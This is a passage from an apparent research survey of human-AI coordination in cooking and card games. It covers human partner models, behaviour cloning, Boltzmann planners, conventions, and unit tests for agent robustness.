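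This worst case doesn't show how often real advice does harm. Changing one reward in the same example reverses the effect, so that a person who follows some of the advice does better than either the person or the algorithm alone. But partial acceptance is common. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a field experiment in which merchants overrode a decision tool's recommendations 71% of the time, and profitability fell by 5.8%.

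### The 2019 experiment with cloned partners

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether an agent benefits from having even a crude model of its human partner. They recorded pairs of people playing Overcooked-AI through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk. After discarding incomplete games and those with very low scores, they had 12 games for Forced Coordination, 15 for Counter Circuit, 17 for Asymmetric Advantages and 16 for each of the other two layouts. Each game lasted about 1,200 time steps.

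For each layout, the games were split at random into two groups, and a separate human model was trained on each group by behaviour cloning. One model served as a training partner. The other, called the human proxy, served only as a test partner, so that an agent could not succeed just by memorising the partner it had trained with. The separation was limited, though, because both models were trained by the same method on games from the same pool of players.

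The main comparison involved five kinds of agent:

| Agent | How it learned |
|---|---|
| Self-play | by playing with copies of itself |
| Population | by playing within a group of three learning agents |
| Imitation | by cloning recorded human play |
| Human-aware | by playing with the cloned training partner |
| Gold standard | by playing with the human proxy itself |

Training the human-aware agent puts the reduction into practice by treating the cloned partner's actions as part of the game. When training started with a competent cloned partner, the agent tended to let the partner do the cooking and never learned to play well. Carroll and colleagues therefore began with self-play and gradually switched to the cloned partner, except in Forced Coordination, where neither player can score alone.

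Each agent's score with the human proxy was averaged over 100 games of 400 time steps, and the reinforcement-learning agents were trained with five random seeds. The self-play and population agents did very well when paired with agents of their own kind, but with the proxy they struggled to match even the imitation agent. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy and came closer to the gold standard.

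The proxy's weakness explains only part of the agents' lower scores. Even the gold-standard agent scored less with the proxy than self-play agents did together, but the self-play agent scored well below the gold standard with the same partner. This gap estimates the self-play agent's regret. The estimate may be too low, because the gold-standard agent also learned by trial and error and may have missed the true best response. In Asymmetric Advantages, a team of one agent and the proxy outscored two self-play agents in one seating, which suggests that the agents trained by reinforcement learning had not fully learned one of the roles.

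Carroll and colleagues also tested planning agents on the two layouts where the computation was feasible. A planner that modeled its partner as optimal did very well when paired with itself and far worse with the slower proxy. Giving it the exact proxy model solved the problem. A planner with the other cloned model often got stuck in loops with the proxy until the game ended, so an inexact partner model could greatly impair the performance of an agent that relied on it completely.

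### The user study

For the user study, Carroll and colleagues recruited 60 people on Mechanical Turk. Each person played all five layouts with one kind of agent: self-play, population or human-aware. The human-aware agent scored higher than both others in three layouts and about as high as the better of them in the remaining two. Over all layouts, its advantage was statistically significant against the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population agent (p < .01). The layouts differed in ways that the researchers attribute to the quality of the human model and of the agent's training:

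| Layout | Human-aware agent with people | Suggested explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | beat the other agents and human pairs | good human model, good training |
| Coordination Ring | beat the other agents and human pairs | good human model, good training |
| Asymmetric Advantages | beat the other agents and human pairs in one seating, less successful in the other | in the weaker seating, the agent had learned to leave most of the work to its partner |
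| Forced Coordination | less benefit from the human model | the model predicted people poorly |
| Counter Circuit | less benefit from the human model | the model predicted people poorly |

The self-play agents had habits suited only to playing with copies of themselves. In Asymmetric Advantages they used only the top pot, and would wait there for a soup while the person filled the bottom one. In Coordination Ring they usually acted as if both players would circle in the same direction for a given part of the task, and they kept colliding with people who went the other way until those people gave in. The human-aware agent used both pots, and when carrying onions it tended to adapt its route to the person's.

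These results leave out some of the most difficult partners. Many participants made little effort to cook and mainly watched the agent or got in its way, perhaps because they knew it was an AI and wanted to see where it would fail. Carroll and colleagues removed 41 games in all before the main analysis. With the uncooperative games included, the human-aware agent's advantage over the self-play agent just missed statistical significance (p = .06). The exclusion makes sense for comparing how well agents cooperate with willing partners, but an agent used in a product would also encounter unwilling ones.

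### Why the effect was weaker with people

The human-aware agent's advantage was smaller with people than with the proxy. One likely reason is that the proxy resembled the training partner more than a real person did. Carroll and colleagues suggest that people's ability to adapt also reduced the advantage. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept trying to take one route to the serving area even when the person was standing in the way. People could learn this and move aside, but the proxy could not. This would help the self-play agent most, because the human-aware agent had fewer odd habits to work around. The human-aware agent also could not learn to take advantage of people's adaptability, because its training partner did not adapt.

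This explanation was a guess from watching games, and later evidence supports only part of it. People do adapt to an AI partner, but this doesn't always raise the team's score. In a study described in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people who played repeated games of Overcooked with an AI delivered a growing share of the dishes themselves, but the team's overall performance did not visibly improve. Pairs of people did improve over time in the same research.

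### Human data or more variety

Carroll and colleagues also considered another explanation for the main result. A cloned human behaves more randomly than a self-play partner and so takes the agent into a wider range of states, and this variety may have helped more than any resemblance to people. They thought this unlikely but proposed testing it by training one agent on arbitrary kitchens and seeing whether self-play then worked better.

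Later studies support the alternative more than expected. *OvercookedV2* reports self-play and cross-play scores for ten independently trained agents in the original five layouts. The researchers then repeated the training with extra starting states taken from games between different agents. Each agent still trained only with itself, without human data.

| Layout | Standard: self-play | Standard: cross-play | Extra states: self-play | Extra states: cross-play |
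|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In Forced Coordination, the extra states almost removed the gap between self-play and cross-play. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, they removed much of it, leaving gaps of 71 and 44 points. Unfamiliar states therefore account for much of self-play's failures with other agents.

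Cross-play between similar agents can still miss failures that occur with people. The table has almost no gap for Cramped Room, but when the same researchers tried Carroll and colleagues' published agents there, the agents made no meaningful progress once a human had left plates on several counters.

In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) ran essentially the test that Carroll and colleagues had proposed. They trained self-play agents on a huge variety of computer-generated kitchens. When paired with people, these agents scored higher than agents that had trained with varied partners in one kitchen, and participants rated them more highly.

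Jha and colleagues also used a game much like the fire task, in which two players must go to different green squares. Agents trained with random starting positions and goals earned 0.931 of the maximum with new partners, against 0.955 for an ideal agent that responds perfectly to its partner. The fire task has only one step, but in this game each player could see where the other was heading and choose the remaining square, so an agent could succeed without knowing its partner's policy in advance.

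Training with varied partners can also replace human data. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, 2021), an agent that learned a best response to many self-play agents, including earlier, less skilled versions of them, scored higher with people than an agent trained with a model cloned from human play. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* combines varied partners with varied kitchens. Its agent had the highest average score with 73 people in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, ahead of agents trained with only one kind of variety. Carroll and colleagues were right that a high self-play score does not reliably predict performance with other partners, but a model of human play is only one of several remedies.

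The newest systems do not need training partners. Chirra and colleagues asked language models to write policies as computer code that would work with independently made partners, and let the models test drafts only in self-play. In one kitchen from *OvercookedV2*, ordinary self-play agents scored 172 with themselves and 36 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents from other training runs. Policies by GPT-6 Astra scored 198 in self-play and 191 in cross-play, and those by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 and 196.

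Information about the partner still made a large difference in the card game Hanabi, where the test partner was a program that follows conventions used by human players. Claude Fable 5.1's policies averaged 14.9 points with it, and 20.3 after the model had read a description of the conventions. The program scores 21.1 with a copy of itself. Chirra and colleagues caution that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in the real world, since every partner in their tests was a program.

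## Models of the human partner and their errors

When a program replaces the human partner, its designers have to assume something about how people behave. They can copy recordings of people, start from the goal of the task and add mistakes, or let the partners learn by themselves. Each approach has its typical errors, which affect every agent trained or tested with the model.

### Models cloned from recordings

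Behaviour cloning assumes that future users will resemble the recorded people and will meet similar situations. The second assumption often fails because of the clone's own mistakes. An action that people rarely take puts the clone in a state with little or no data, so its next action is partly a guess and may lead to a state even less like the recorded ones. If the clone makes such a mistake on one move in a hundred, it will make at least one in about 48% of 65-move games.

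A clone can also get stuck. If it chooses actions from the current state alone and tries to move into a blocked square, the state may not change, so its action probabilities stay the same. A clone that repeats the move with probability 0.95 then spends 20 steps there on average, and one that always takes its most probable action never leaves.

Even a large set of recordings doesn't prevent such failures. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) describes clones of Hanabi players trained on 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own. The top score is 25, and three mistakes end the game with a score of 0. The two-player clones correctly predicted 66% and 71% of moves in games kept out of training. But when they played with copies of themselves, they scored 0 in 11% and 18% of games.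 The three-player clones scored 0 in 76% and 66% of games.

### The Hanabi proxies

Dizdarević and colleagues repaired the clones with reinforcement learning. Each clone continued training in self-play, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour:

training loss = (1 − λ) × self-play loss + λ × D(clone, proxy)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the proxy's action probabilities move away from the clone's, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, training produced policies that were weak, incompatible with human play, or both. With it, the researchers obtained four human proxies, two for two-player games and two for three-player games. The two-player proxies scored 22.6 and 23.0 when paired with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 points more than the clones, and scored 0 in at most one game in a thousand.

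To check that the proxies still played like people, Dizdarević and colleagues compared them with the recordings. Each two-player proxy predicted 63% of held-out moves, somewhat fewer than its clone. The person's move was among the proxy's four most likely choices 95% of the time. When a hint was available, the proxies gave one on 45% and 48% of turns, compared with 47% for people. The proxies also scored well in most games with the original clones, but some games failed completely.

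These checks all rely on recorded games between people or on models of those games. The players came from one website and followed the H-group conventions, a collection of shared techniques for giving and reading hints, so a newcomer would play differently. Dizdarević and colleagues say the ultimate validation would be to have people play with the proxies, which they leave to future work.

Researchers who enter the challenge can train on only 1,858 of the two-player games, and the proxies themselves stay private so that nobody can train with them. The first results for two players were:

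| Agent | Average score with the proxies | Error in predicting people's moves |
|---|---|---|
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 |
| Best response to a clone of the full data | 22.59 | 5.00 |
| Off-belief learning, no human data | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Best response to a clone of the released games | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Trained with a population of self-play agents | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
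| Language model DeepSeek-R1, with written conventions | 9.91 | not tested |
| Clone of the released games | 2.12 | 0.86 |

Off-belief learning trains an agent to interpret a partner's past actions as if a fixed reference policy had chosen them, which discourages private codes. The clone in the last row predicted people's moves better than any other agent in the table but was the worst partner. We therefore can't infer from a model's accuracy on individual moves that it will play well through a whole game.

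More recent agents score higher. Chirra and colleagues trained neural networks in self-play while pushing their play towards that of a program GPT-6 Astra had written from a description of the conventions. These hybrids averaged 21.75 with the proxies, while off-belief learning averaged 19.70 in the same comparison.

### Planners with built-in faults

A planner needs no recordings. It works out how much each action is worth for the task, and its designers then add human-like faults. The most common fault is noise. In the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action grows exponentially with its value Q:

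P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

The parameter β sets how rational the person is. If two actions differ in value by one point, the person picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, about 80% at β = 1.4, and more than 99% at β = 5.

The model assumes that mistakes are independent. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, object that people tend to repeat theirs. In their example, a commuter takes a longer route to work four days running. If the model gave that route a 20% chance on the first day, it still gives it 20% on the fifth, because past choices don't affect its predictions. If instead one commuter in five always takes the longer route and the rest never do, the first-day forecast is the same, but one day's choice is enough to predict every later day. An agent can learn to work around a habit like this, but not if its model treats mistakes as independent.

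To correct this, Laidlaw and Dragan apply the same exponential rule to whole policies, so that P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)), where J is the expected return. They approximate this distribution by training a neural network that receives the state and a few random numbers, drawn once for each simulated person. Different numbers produce different habits, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right. From a few of a person's actions, the method can infer which numbers fit that person.

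In Overcooked-AI, this model predicted real people far better than the ordinary Boltzmann model and about as well as a behavior-cloned model, with far less data. An agent that used it also collaborated better with a simulated human. But the method needs a known reward and a person who plays reasonably well, so it would poorly predict someone who is confused about the rules or has a goal other than making soup.

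*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) lets β depend on the state, so a cook can be reliable at the onion dispenser and careless at a crowded pot. Knott and colleagues create a population by varying a planner's parameters. Their planner also takes random actions after being stuck for some time, which directly addresses the clone's problem. It otherwise has no memory, so it can't learn a partner's habits. Such planners have only the faults their designers thought to include.

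### Populations of self-trained partners

Designers can also use a population of self-play agents and their earlier versions, as Strouse did in fictitious co-play. This method relies on the population's behaviour covering what people do, although nothing in the training favours human habits. Laidlaw and Dragan point out that a population with too little variety won't prepare an agent for people, while too much variety can make cooperation impossible.

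Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, reported a possible drawback of training with such varied partners. They built a kitchen in which dishes with mixed ingredients earn more points but require the cooks to pass ingredients across a central counter. Two scripted cooks who did this earned 408 points, while two who worked separately earned 306. Agents trained by fictitious co-play earned about as much as the separate cooks, and people who played with them could not get far beyond that score. Paleja and colleagues suspect that the agents learned to rely on themselves because about a third of their training partners acted completely at random, but they didn't test this by removing those partners. If they are right, a test with weak partners would make such an agent look robust without showing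 how little it gains from a good partner.

### Limits on reaction time and perception

Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026), in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, vary the partners by giving them different physical limits. In their version of the game Lunar Lander, the partner controls the side thrusters and the agent controls the main engine, so neither can land the craft alone.

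The partners learn to earn the ordinary reward, but with human-like delays. On average, what a partner sees is 80 to 110 milliseconds old, and its action takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to reach the game. It must then wait 120 to 150 milliseconds before starting another. Partners also notice a change in speed or tilt only when it exceeds a set fraction of the last value they noticed, roughly 7 to 11% for speed and 4.5 to 8% for tilt. Each of the 45 training partners has its own limits, within ranges taken from research on people.

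For comparison, 20 people who were new to the game each played ten rounds alone. Simmons and colleagues measured 22 features of play and calculated the distance between groups of players, where 0 would mean identical distributions. The constrained partners were 4.12 from the people and ordinary trained agents were 7.41. Two random halves of the human group were 1.19 apart on average, so the constrained partners were closer to people but still clearly different. Some of the features show where:

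| Feature | People | Constrained partners | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Time to correct a tilt | 286 ms | 131 ms | 146 ms |
| Share of time with neither control pressed | 45% | 31% | 45% |

The limits make the presses longer and less frequent, as one would expect. They don't reproduce people's slow corrections, their pauses or their preference for one side, and the partners vary less than people do in how long they press the main engine. Since the people played alone, the comparison also doesn't measure how they respond to a partner.

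Agents trained with these partners did about as well as population-trained agents when both were paired with the same unfamiliar programs. The differences were 4 to 5 points on scores of around 250, too small to distinguish from chance. Simmons and colleagues plan a study with 100 people to test whether rankings from cross-play hold with human partners.

### Conventions

A model can match a person's skill and reaction time and still follow different conventions. In Coordination Ring, for example, it may circle clockwise when the person would go anticlockwise.

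An agent can tell conventions from rules by playing with many partners. If they all choose the same action in a state, the rules probably determine it. If they split between several actions that all work, they probably follow different conventions. Shih and colleagues build an agent with one component for the task and a separate one for each partner, so it can keep what it knows about the rules when it meets someone new. Their model assumes that a partner's choices in different states are independent. This assumption is convenient but unrealistic for habits such as keeping to the right, which affect many states at once.

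Skilled players still need shared conventions. In *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), Hanabi experts with more than 500 hours of experience played with strangers. Two AI agents outscored the experts overall, but the experts did better than the agents when the stranger was another expert. Each group had few games, so the size of that advantage is uncertain.

Testing an agent with a partner that follows one convention shows only how well the agent copes with that convention. Chirra and colleagues' off-belief agents averaged 19.70 with the human proxies and 5.19 with the Will-Hanabi bot, a program that follows the first level of the H-group conventions. The proxies come from players who use conventions from the same collection but mix and adapt the techniques. An agent can therefore succeed with one humanlike partner and fail with another, even when both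 are drawn from the same community.

### People who change

Most of these models keep the partner's policy fixed. The Hanabi proxies have memory, so an unexpected hint can change their later choices within a game. But they carry nothing over to the next game, whereas a person may have learned something.

When the partner's policy changes, the agent's one-player problem changes too, and old experience can be misleading. Radanovic and colleagues therefore give recent games more weight. Their simplest method restarts learning at regular intervals, but this can change the agent's behaviour abruptly, and a person might react badly. A second method blends several lengths of memory so that the agent changes gradually.

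The shortfall that Radanovic and colleagues measure is also harder to interpret when the partner reacts to the agent. They calculate it with the partner's actual policies held fixed, but a person who reacts to the agent would have behaved differently with a different agent. To draw conclusions about the joint score, they need an extra condition that limits how much damage the partner's poor choices can do.

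Wang, Tian and colleagues divide changing behaviour into periods in which the person does one thing. *Beyond Single Stationary Policies* uses four categories in the cooking game: filling pots, delivering soup, doing both, and anything else. The researchers train one agent policy for each category and choose between them by comparing the person's recent actions with each category. With scripted partners that switched jobs, this method beat the alternatives in most cases, and an agent trained with one fixed human model did significantly worse.

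*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) treats the partner's strategy as a hidden parameter that may change within a game. The agent tracks it with the fixed-share algorithm, which regularly returns a little belief to strategies that recent evidence has made unlikely.

This helps in the repeated fire task, where one type of partner takes the extinguisher with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. After a partner has taken it five times in a row, an agent using ordinary Bayesian updating assigns a probability above 99.99% to the first type. If the partner's preference then flips, the agent needs six contrary choices before it favours the second type. If the agent instead moves 5% of its belief in each type to the other after every round, its belief in the first type levels off at about 94%, and two contrary choices are enough.

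Neither method's tracking step models how the agent causes the switch. A cook who stops fetching plates because the agent always brings them looks the same to both methods as one who has lost interest.

### Three causes of a low score

Suppose an agent and a partner model score 60 points in a kitchen where 160 are possible. The agent may be brittle, meaning that it fails in unfamiliar states whatever its partner intends. The model may behave unlike any person, or the two may follow incompatible conventions. The score is the same in each case, so a tester has to change one thing at a time:

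| Suspected cause | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Brittle agent | Start the agent in unfamiliar states, with a copy of itself as partner | It fails even though both players share its conventions |
| Model unlike people | Replace the model with people | The same agent scores very differently |
| Incompatible conventions | Give the agent the partner's convention | Its score with the partner jumps, while its self-play score hardly rises |

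*OvercookedV2* includes a variant of Cat & Dog in which brittleness alone causes the failure. Alice presses one of several buttons, and a numbered bulb lights up. Whichever button she presses, the number is odd for one animal and even for the other, so Bob can always name the animal without any prior agreement. Agents trained in self-play still failed with new partners, because each Bob had learned only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got perfect scores with every partner.

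The same researchers tried a wider range of starting states in kitchens that require communication. In one, a cook reveals the recipe by starting to make it. Cross-play rose from 36 to 112 points while self-play stayed at about 170, so brittleness explained much of the original gap. In another, the cooks have to invent signals as they play. Cross-play only improved from −81 to −55 and the gap to self-play didn't shrink, so brittleness can't be the main problem in that kitchen.

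Chirra and colleagues' Hanabi results come close to isolating the effect of conventions. Networks trained by one self-play method averaged about 24.5 with copies of themselves and nearly the same with networks from other training runs, but only 4.4 with the Will-Hanabi bot. When the same method also pushed the networks to play like a program that followed the bot's conventions, their score with the bot rose to 22.0. Their self-play score was 24.3, so general improvement in play can't explain the gain.

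The tester needs to test the agent with people to find out whether the model is at fault. Comparing the model with recorded play, as Simmons and colleagues did, is cheaper and can expose an unrealistic model, but passing that comparison isn't enough, as the Hanabi clones show. The first few games with people are the most useful, because people may later adapt to the agent in ways that hide its weaknesses.

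The causes can also occur together. Paleja and colleagues describe a game in Coordination Ring with one of the published agents from the 2019 cooking experiment. When a person put an ingredient on the central counter for the agent to take, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored 0. The team scored 40 when the person stopped passing and circled the kitchen as the agent did. Paleja and colleagues suggest that the recordings used to build the agent's training partner may not have included passing over the counter. If so, an incomplete partner model could have made the agent brittle.

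A tester could distinguish brittleness from a clash of conventions by pairing the agent with a copy of itself and starting with an ingredient already on the counter. If the agent froze again, it would be brittle. If it played normally, the more likely explanation would be that the person was waiting to pass ingredients while the agent's strategy relied on both cooks circling.

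## Edge cases in states and in partners

The agent that froze in Coordination Ring faced an unusual state and an unusual partner at once, with an ingredient on the central counter and a person who kept passing. Knott and colleagues test for unusual states and unusual partners separately. They borrow their method from software engineering, where programmers usually write unit tests rather than prove that a program is correct. A unit test runs one part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with a known right answer.

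### The argument for testing both inputs

The argument has four steps:

1. A multiplayer MDP and a policy for the human together define a collaborative task.
2. Edge cases therefore lie in the states or in the human's policy.
3. Average scores and user studies of ordinary size miss most edge cases.
4. Designers should therefore write tests for unusual states and for unusual partners.

Step 2 leaves out the actions, the transition function and the reward. In Overcooked-AI these are the same in every game, so the agent can't encounter unfamiliar ones. In a real kitchen, a burner might heat slowly or a button might jam. A designer can cover such faults by adding them to the state description, but has to think of them first.

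The claim about user studies comes partly from experience. Knott and colleagues first tried to measure robustness by playing their agents with people, but noise and differences between players obscured the results unless the sample was huge. In the earlier example, an agent that fails with one person in 200 averages 199 points instead of 200. If scores have a standard deviation of 40 points, a tester needs about 25,000 games with each agent to tell those averages apart reliably. A tester who already suspects what the rare person does can stage that situation and see the failure within a few games.

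Writing tests by hand is slow. A program could in principle search for bad partners automatically, but unless the search were restricted, it would find only partners who keep the score at zero by blocking the serving area.

### Three classes of test

Knott and colleagues classify a test as measuring robustness to partners if the right behaviour depends on the partner, and robustness to states if it doesn't. For tests of robustness to partners, they also ask whether the agent needs to remember earlier play to know what to do.

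In one state test, an onion lies on a counter, a pot needs an onion, and the partner is holding a plate. The agent is in the best position to fill the pot, and passes if it picks up the onion within a time limit. It should pick up the onion whether the partner is an expert or a beginner.

In one partner test, the agent is in the way of a partner who is carrying a finished soup to the serving area and stubbornly keeps trying to deliver it. With a more accommodating partner, either cook could give way, but here the agent has to move. The agent doesn't need to know which kind of partner it has, because stepping aside works with both.

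The third class requires the agent to have memory. A soup is ready, but the partner has stopped playing, perhaps because the person has left the keyboard. At any single moment, a partner who has left looks the same as one who is about to move. The agent has reason to serve the soup itself only after the partner has stayed still for several steps.

The full suite covers ten situations:

| Class | Situation | What the agent should do |
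|---|---|---|
| State | A finished soup is on a counter | Pick it up and serve it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down |
| State | The agent is in an unlikely place | Keep playing as normal |
| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Keep playing as normal |
| Partner | The partner blocks a dispenser that the agent needs | Take the object from a counter |
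| Partner | Both hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put its own object down |
| Partner | The agent is in the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Partner with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Partner with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

Knott and colleagues first listed situations of this general kind, then turned each into one or two concrete scenes in which the right behaviour would be obvious to a person with time to think. They wrote several versions of each scene, with the cooks and objects in slightly different places, because a trained agent may pass a test and then fail it when an irrelevant plate moves by one square. Tests of ordinary programs rarely need such variations. Finally, they watched trained agents play, and played with them in deliberately odd ways, to find situations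 they had missed.

### The 2021 experiment

The researchers developed this method on Carroll and colleagues' layouts. The tests might have suited only those kitchens, so the researchers designed four new kitchens for the main experiment. *Bottleneck* has a corridor that only one cook at a time can pass through, and *Room* is a large open space. In *Center Objects*, the fastest route for carrying things runs through a middle passage that usually fits only one cook. In *Center Pots*, the cooks have to go around pots in the middle.

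All the agents were trained with reinforcement learning and used recurrent networks, which let them remember a partner's earlier actions. Their training partners were clones of recorded players, planners with human-like faults, or both. Knott and colleagues ran each test 50 times and used the share of successes as the score. For comparison, they measured each agent's average reward with 20 validation partners it had not trained with, ten clones and ten planners.

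None of the trained agents scored above 65% on the tests. To check that the tests were reasonable, the researchers also ran them on their planner, which lists the jobs to be done, chooses one and works out a path. With its most capable settings, it scored 86% on state tests, 95% on partner tests and 75% on tests of partner with memory. They also tested a version of the planner fitted to human play and the best clone for each kitchen:

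| Player tested | State | Partner | Partner with memory | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | not given |
| Planner fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
| Best clone | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The last two rows are strong evidence that average reward hides failures. The fitted planner earned only 8% more than the clone but passed almost four times as many state tests. The clone's poor result also matters for training, because an agent that practises with clones learns from partners that often can't handle a plate on a counter.

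The planner's 75% on the memory tests is harder to interpret, because the planner has almost no memory. It is probably capable enough to do whatever job is most urgent, so it serves the waiting soup without detecting that the partner has stopped. A proper test of memory would need a matching scene with an active partner, in which the agent should leave the soup alone. Mon-Williams and colleagues built a similar requirement, which they call "collaborative pressure", into their experiments. It requires that the agent's best policy depend on hidden characteristics of the partner.

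Knott and colleagues had written down five expectations before comparing the training methods:

| Expectation | Result |
|---|---|
| The tests and average reward will often disagree | Supported, though some changes moved both in the same direction |
| Varied starting states will improve state robustness | Supported |
| Training with a planner will give better state robustness than training with a clone | Supported only without varied starting states |
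| Training with many partners will improve robustness, especially to partners | True for clones, but many planners had no effect or did harm |
| A mixture of clones and planners will beat either alone | Not supported by the tests, where the mixture was about level with clones alone |

The mixture raised average reward, but the gain came entirely from Bottleneck. Knott and colleagues think reward rose because the validation partners were also a mixture of clones and planners. A designer who looked only at the overall average would have concluded that mixing partners generally improves agents, but the tests showed almost no change in robustness.

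Knott and colleagues were surprised that clones and planners gave opposite results. The clones had all learned from the same recordings and differed only in their random starting weights, whereas the planners differed in how far ahead they looked, how often they paused and whether they took the other cook into account. The researchers suspect that the planners varied too much for the agent to learn to play with all of them. When they trained a separate agent with each of the 20 planners in Counter Circuit, the agents' scores differed widely, which fits that explanation. Every measure improved slowly as the population grew, up to 500 planners.

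### Why varied starting states raised only the test scores

An Overcooked game normally starts with empty pots and clear counters. Once an agent finds a routine that earns points, it has little reason to try anything else, so it gets almost no practice with cluttered counters or abandoned soups. Knott and colleagues gave it that practice by starting training games in states taken from recorded games between people. They were not sure this would work, since people may get into different situations with an AI than with each other.

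Test scores rose for nearly every combination of test class and training partner, but average reward stayed the same for agents trained with clones and fell for those trained with planners. For example, suppose an agent earns 80 points in ordinary games and 20 in the one game in 50 where someone leaves plates lying around, for an average of 78.8. If extra practice brings it to 76 points in both kinds of game, its average falls by nearly 3 points, even though its score in the rare game almost quadruples.

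The numbers are invented, but they show why the two measures can move in opposite directions. The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary play got worse for some agents. Knott and colleagues compare the result to image classification, where making a classifier robust to adversarial examples, images altered to fool it, can also lower its average performance. Varied starts didn't always improve partner-test scores either, and in Center Pots they lowered the scores of agents trained with the planner.

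In *OvercookedV2*, a later study, varied starting states also raised the average, doubling the cross-play score in Coordination Ring. The researchers took every tenth state from games between all pairs of agents in the population that later served as test partners, and collected a new set ten times during training. The agents therefore practised in situations that their test partners would often create. In the 2021 experiment, the extra states came from people but the validation partners were programs, so the practice may have mattered in few of the validation games.

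Training from varied starting states also improved results on many partner tests, even though the training partners stayed the same. A partner who blocks a dispenser or wanders at random soon creates an unfamiliar state, and an agent can fail the test because it never encountered that state in training. The test classes describe what an agent must take into account to behave correctly, but they do not by themselves identify why it failed.

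### Objections to the test suite

Nobody can list every edge case, and Knott and colleagues agree that even a perfect score would not prove an agent robust. They expect others to add tests as they find new failures. They defend the tests in their poster by arguing that average reward covers only the edge cases that the agent happens to meet. This is a good reason to use the tests alongside average reward. But a test score is a poor guide to how often an agent will fail in use, because the suite doesn't weight situations by how common they are.

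Some situations are also hard to test because they have no single right answer. If the partner in the onion test were holding nothing, the agent could reasonably fetch either an onion or a dish, depending on how the partner likes to play. Knott and colleagues discarded such scenes, which they found fairly rare, and suggested that future tests could accept any reasonable action.

That solution would not work for conventions. In the fire task, taking the extinguisher and taking the hydrant are both reasonable, but the players fail if both take the same one. A test that accepted either action would pass an agent that always clashes with its partner, while one that required a specific action would fail an agent for following another equally good convention. Cross-play is better at finding these failures because it scores the two players' choices together.

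The tests may also reflect the researchers' own idea of sensible play. This objection is partly answered by the four new kitchens, where the method produced usable tests even though the researchers had developed it on other layouts. The planner's high score is weaker support because the same team designed both the planner and the tests, and may have built the same assumptions about what a good cook does into both. An independent check would be to ask other people what they would do in each scene.

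### New kitchens as new states

Knott and colleagues trained each agent for one kitchen and argued that true robustness, especially to states, would require varied layouts. In the formal model, a new layout is a new state. Jha and colleagues define a layout as a choice of starting states, with the transition rule and reward unchanged, so the position of a wall is part of the state, like the position of an onion.

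Let J(π, ρ; m) be the expected return of agent π with partner ρ in kitchen m. There are three ways to add variety to training:

- vary the partner: maximise the average of J(π, ρ; m₀) over partners ρ, in one kitchen m₀
- vary the kitchen: maximise the average of J(π, π; m) over kitchens m, in self-play
- vary both: maximise the average of J(π, ρ; m) over partners and kitchens

Training with varied partners alone did not prepare agents for even small changes of layout. Jha and colleagues took agents trained by fictitious co-play, and others trained by a method that adds randomness to the partner, and tested them in 100 new kitchens. Both kinds scored 0 in every kitchen. The researchers think the agents had learned movements, such as going to the third square from the left and interacting, instead of the steps of making soup.

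Jha and colleagues trained their own agents through self-play in kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. The generator takes the walls from one of the five original kitchens, places the equipment at random where the cooks can reach it, and may rotate the result. These agents could play in the new kitchens. Further training in a single layout made them better with new partners there but worse in unfamiliar kitchens.

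In Jha and colleagues' study with 80 people, the agents trained on varied kitchens also collided with their partners least often. However, they scored lower than agents that had practised in the test kitchens with a partly random partner. Jha and colleagues suggest that because their agents adapt readily, playing with a person who plays poorly can lower their score.

Some random layouts are more useful for training than others, and some may be impossible to complete. In *The Overcooked Generalisation Challenge*, Ruhdorfer, Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) train agents using unsupervised environment design, in which an algorithm chooses the training layouts, and test them with unknown partners in unfamiliar kitchens. Jha and colleagues object that this setup can generate kitchens where cooperation is impossible, and that its agents performed poorly with new partners. *Automatic Curriculum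 Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) avoids impossible layouts by checking that the cooks can reach everything in each of its 6,000 kitchens. Choosing training kitchens by the agent's return worked better than choosing them by its estimated regret, though the comparison used only three random seeds.

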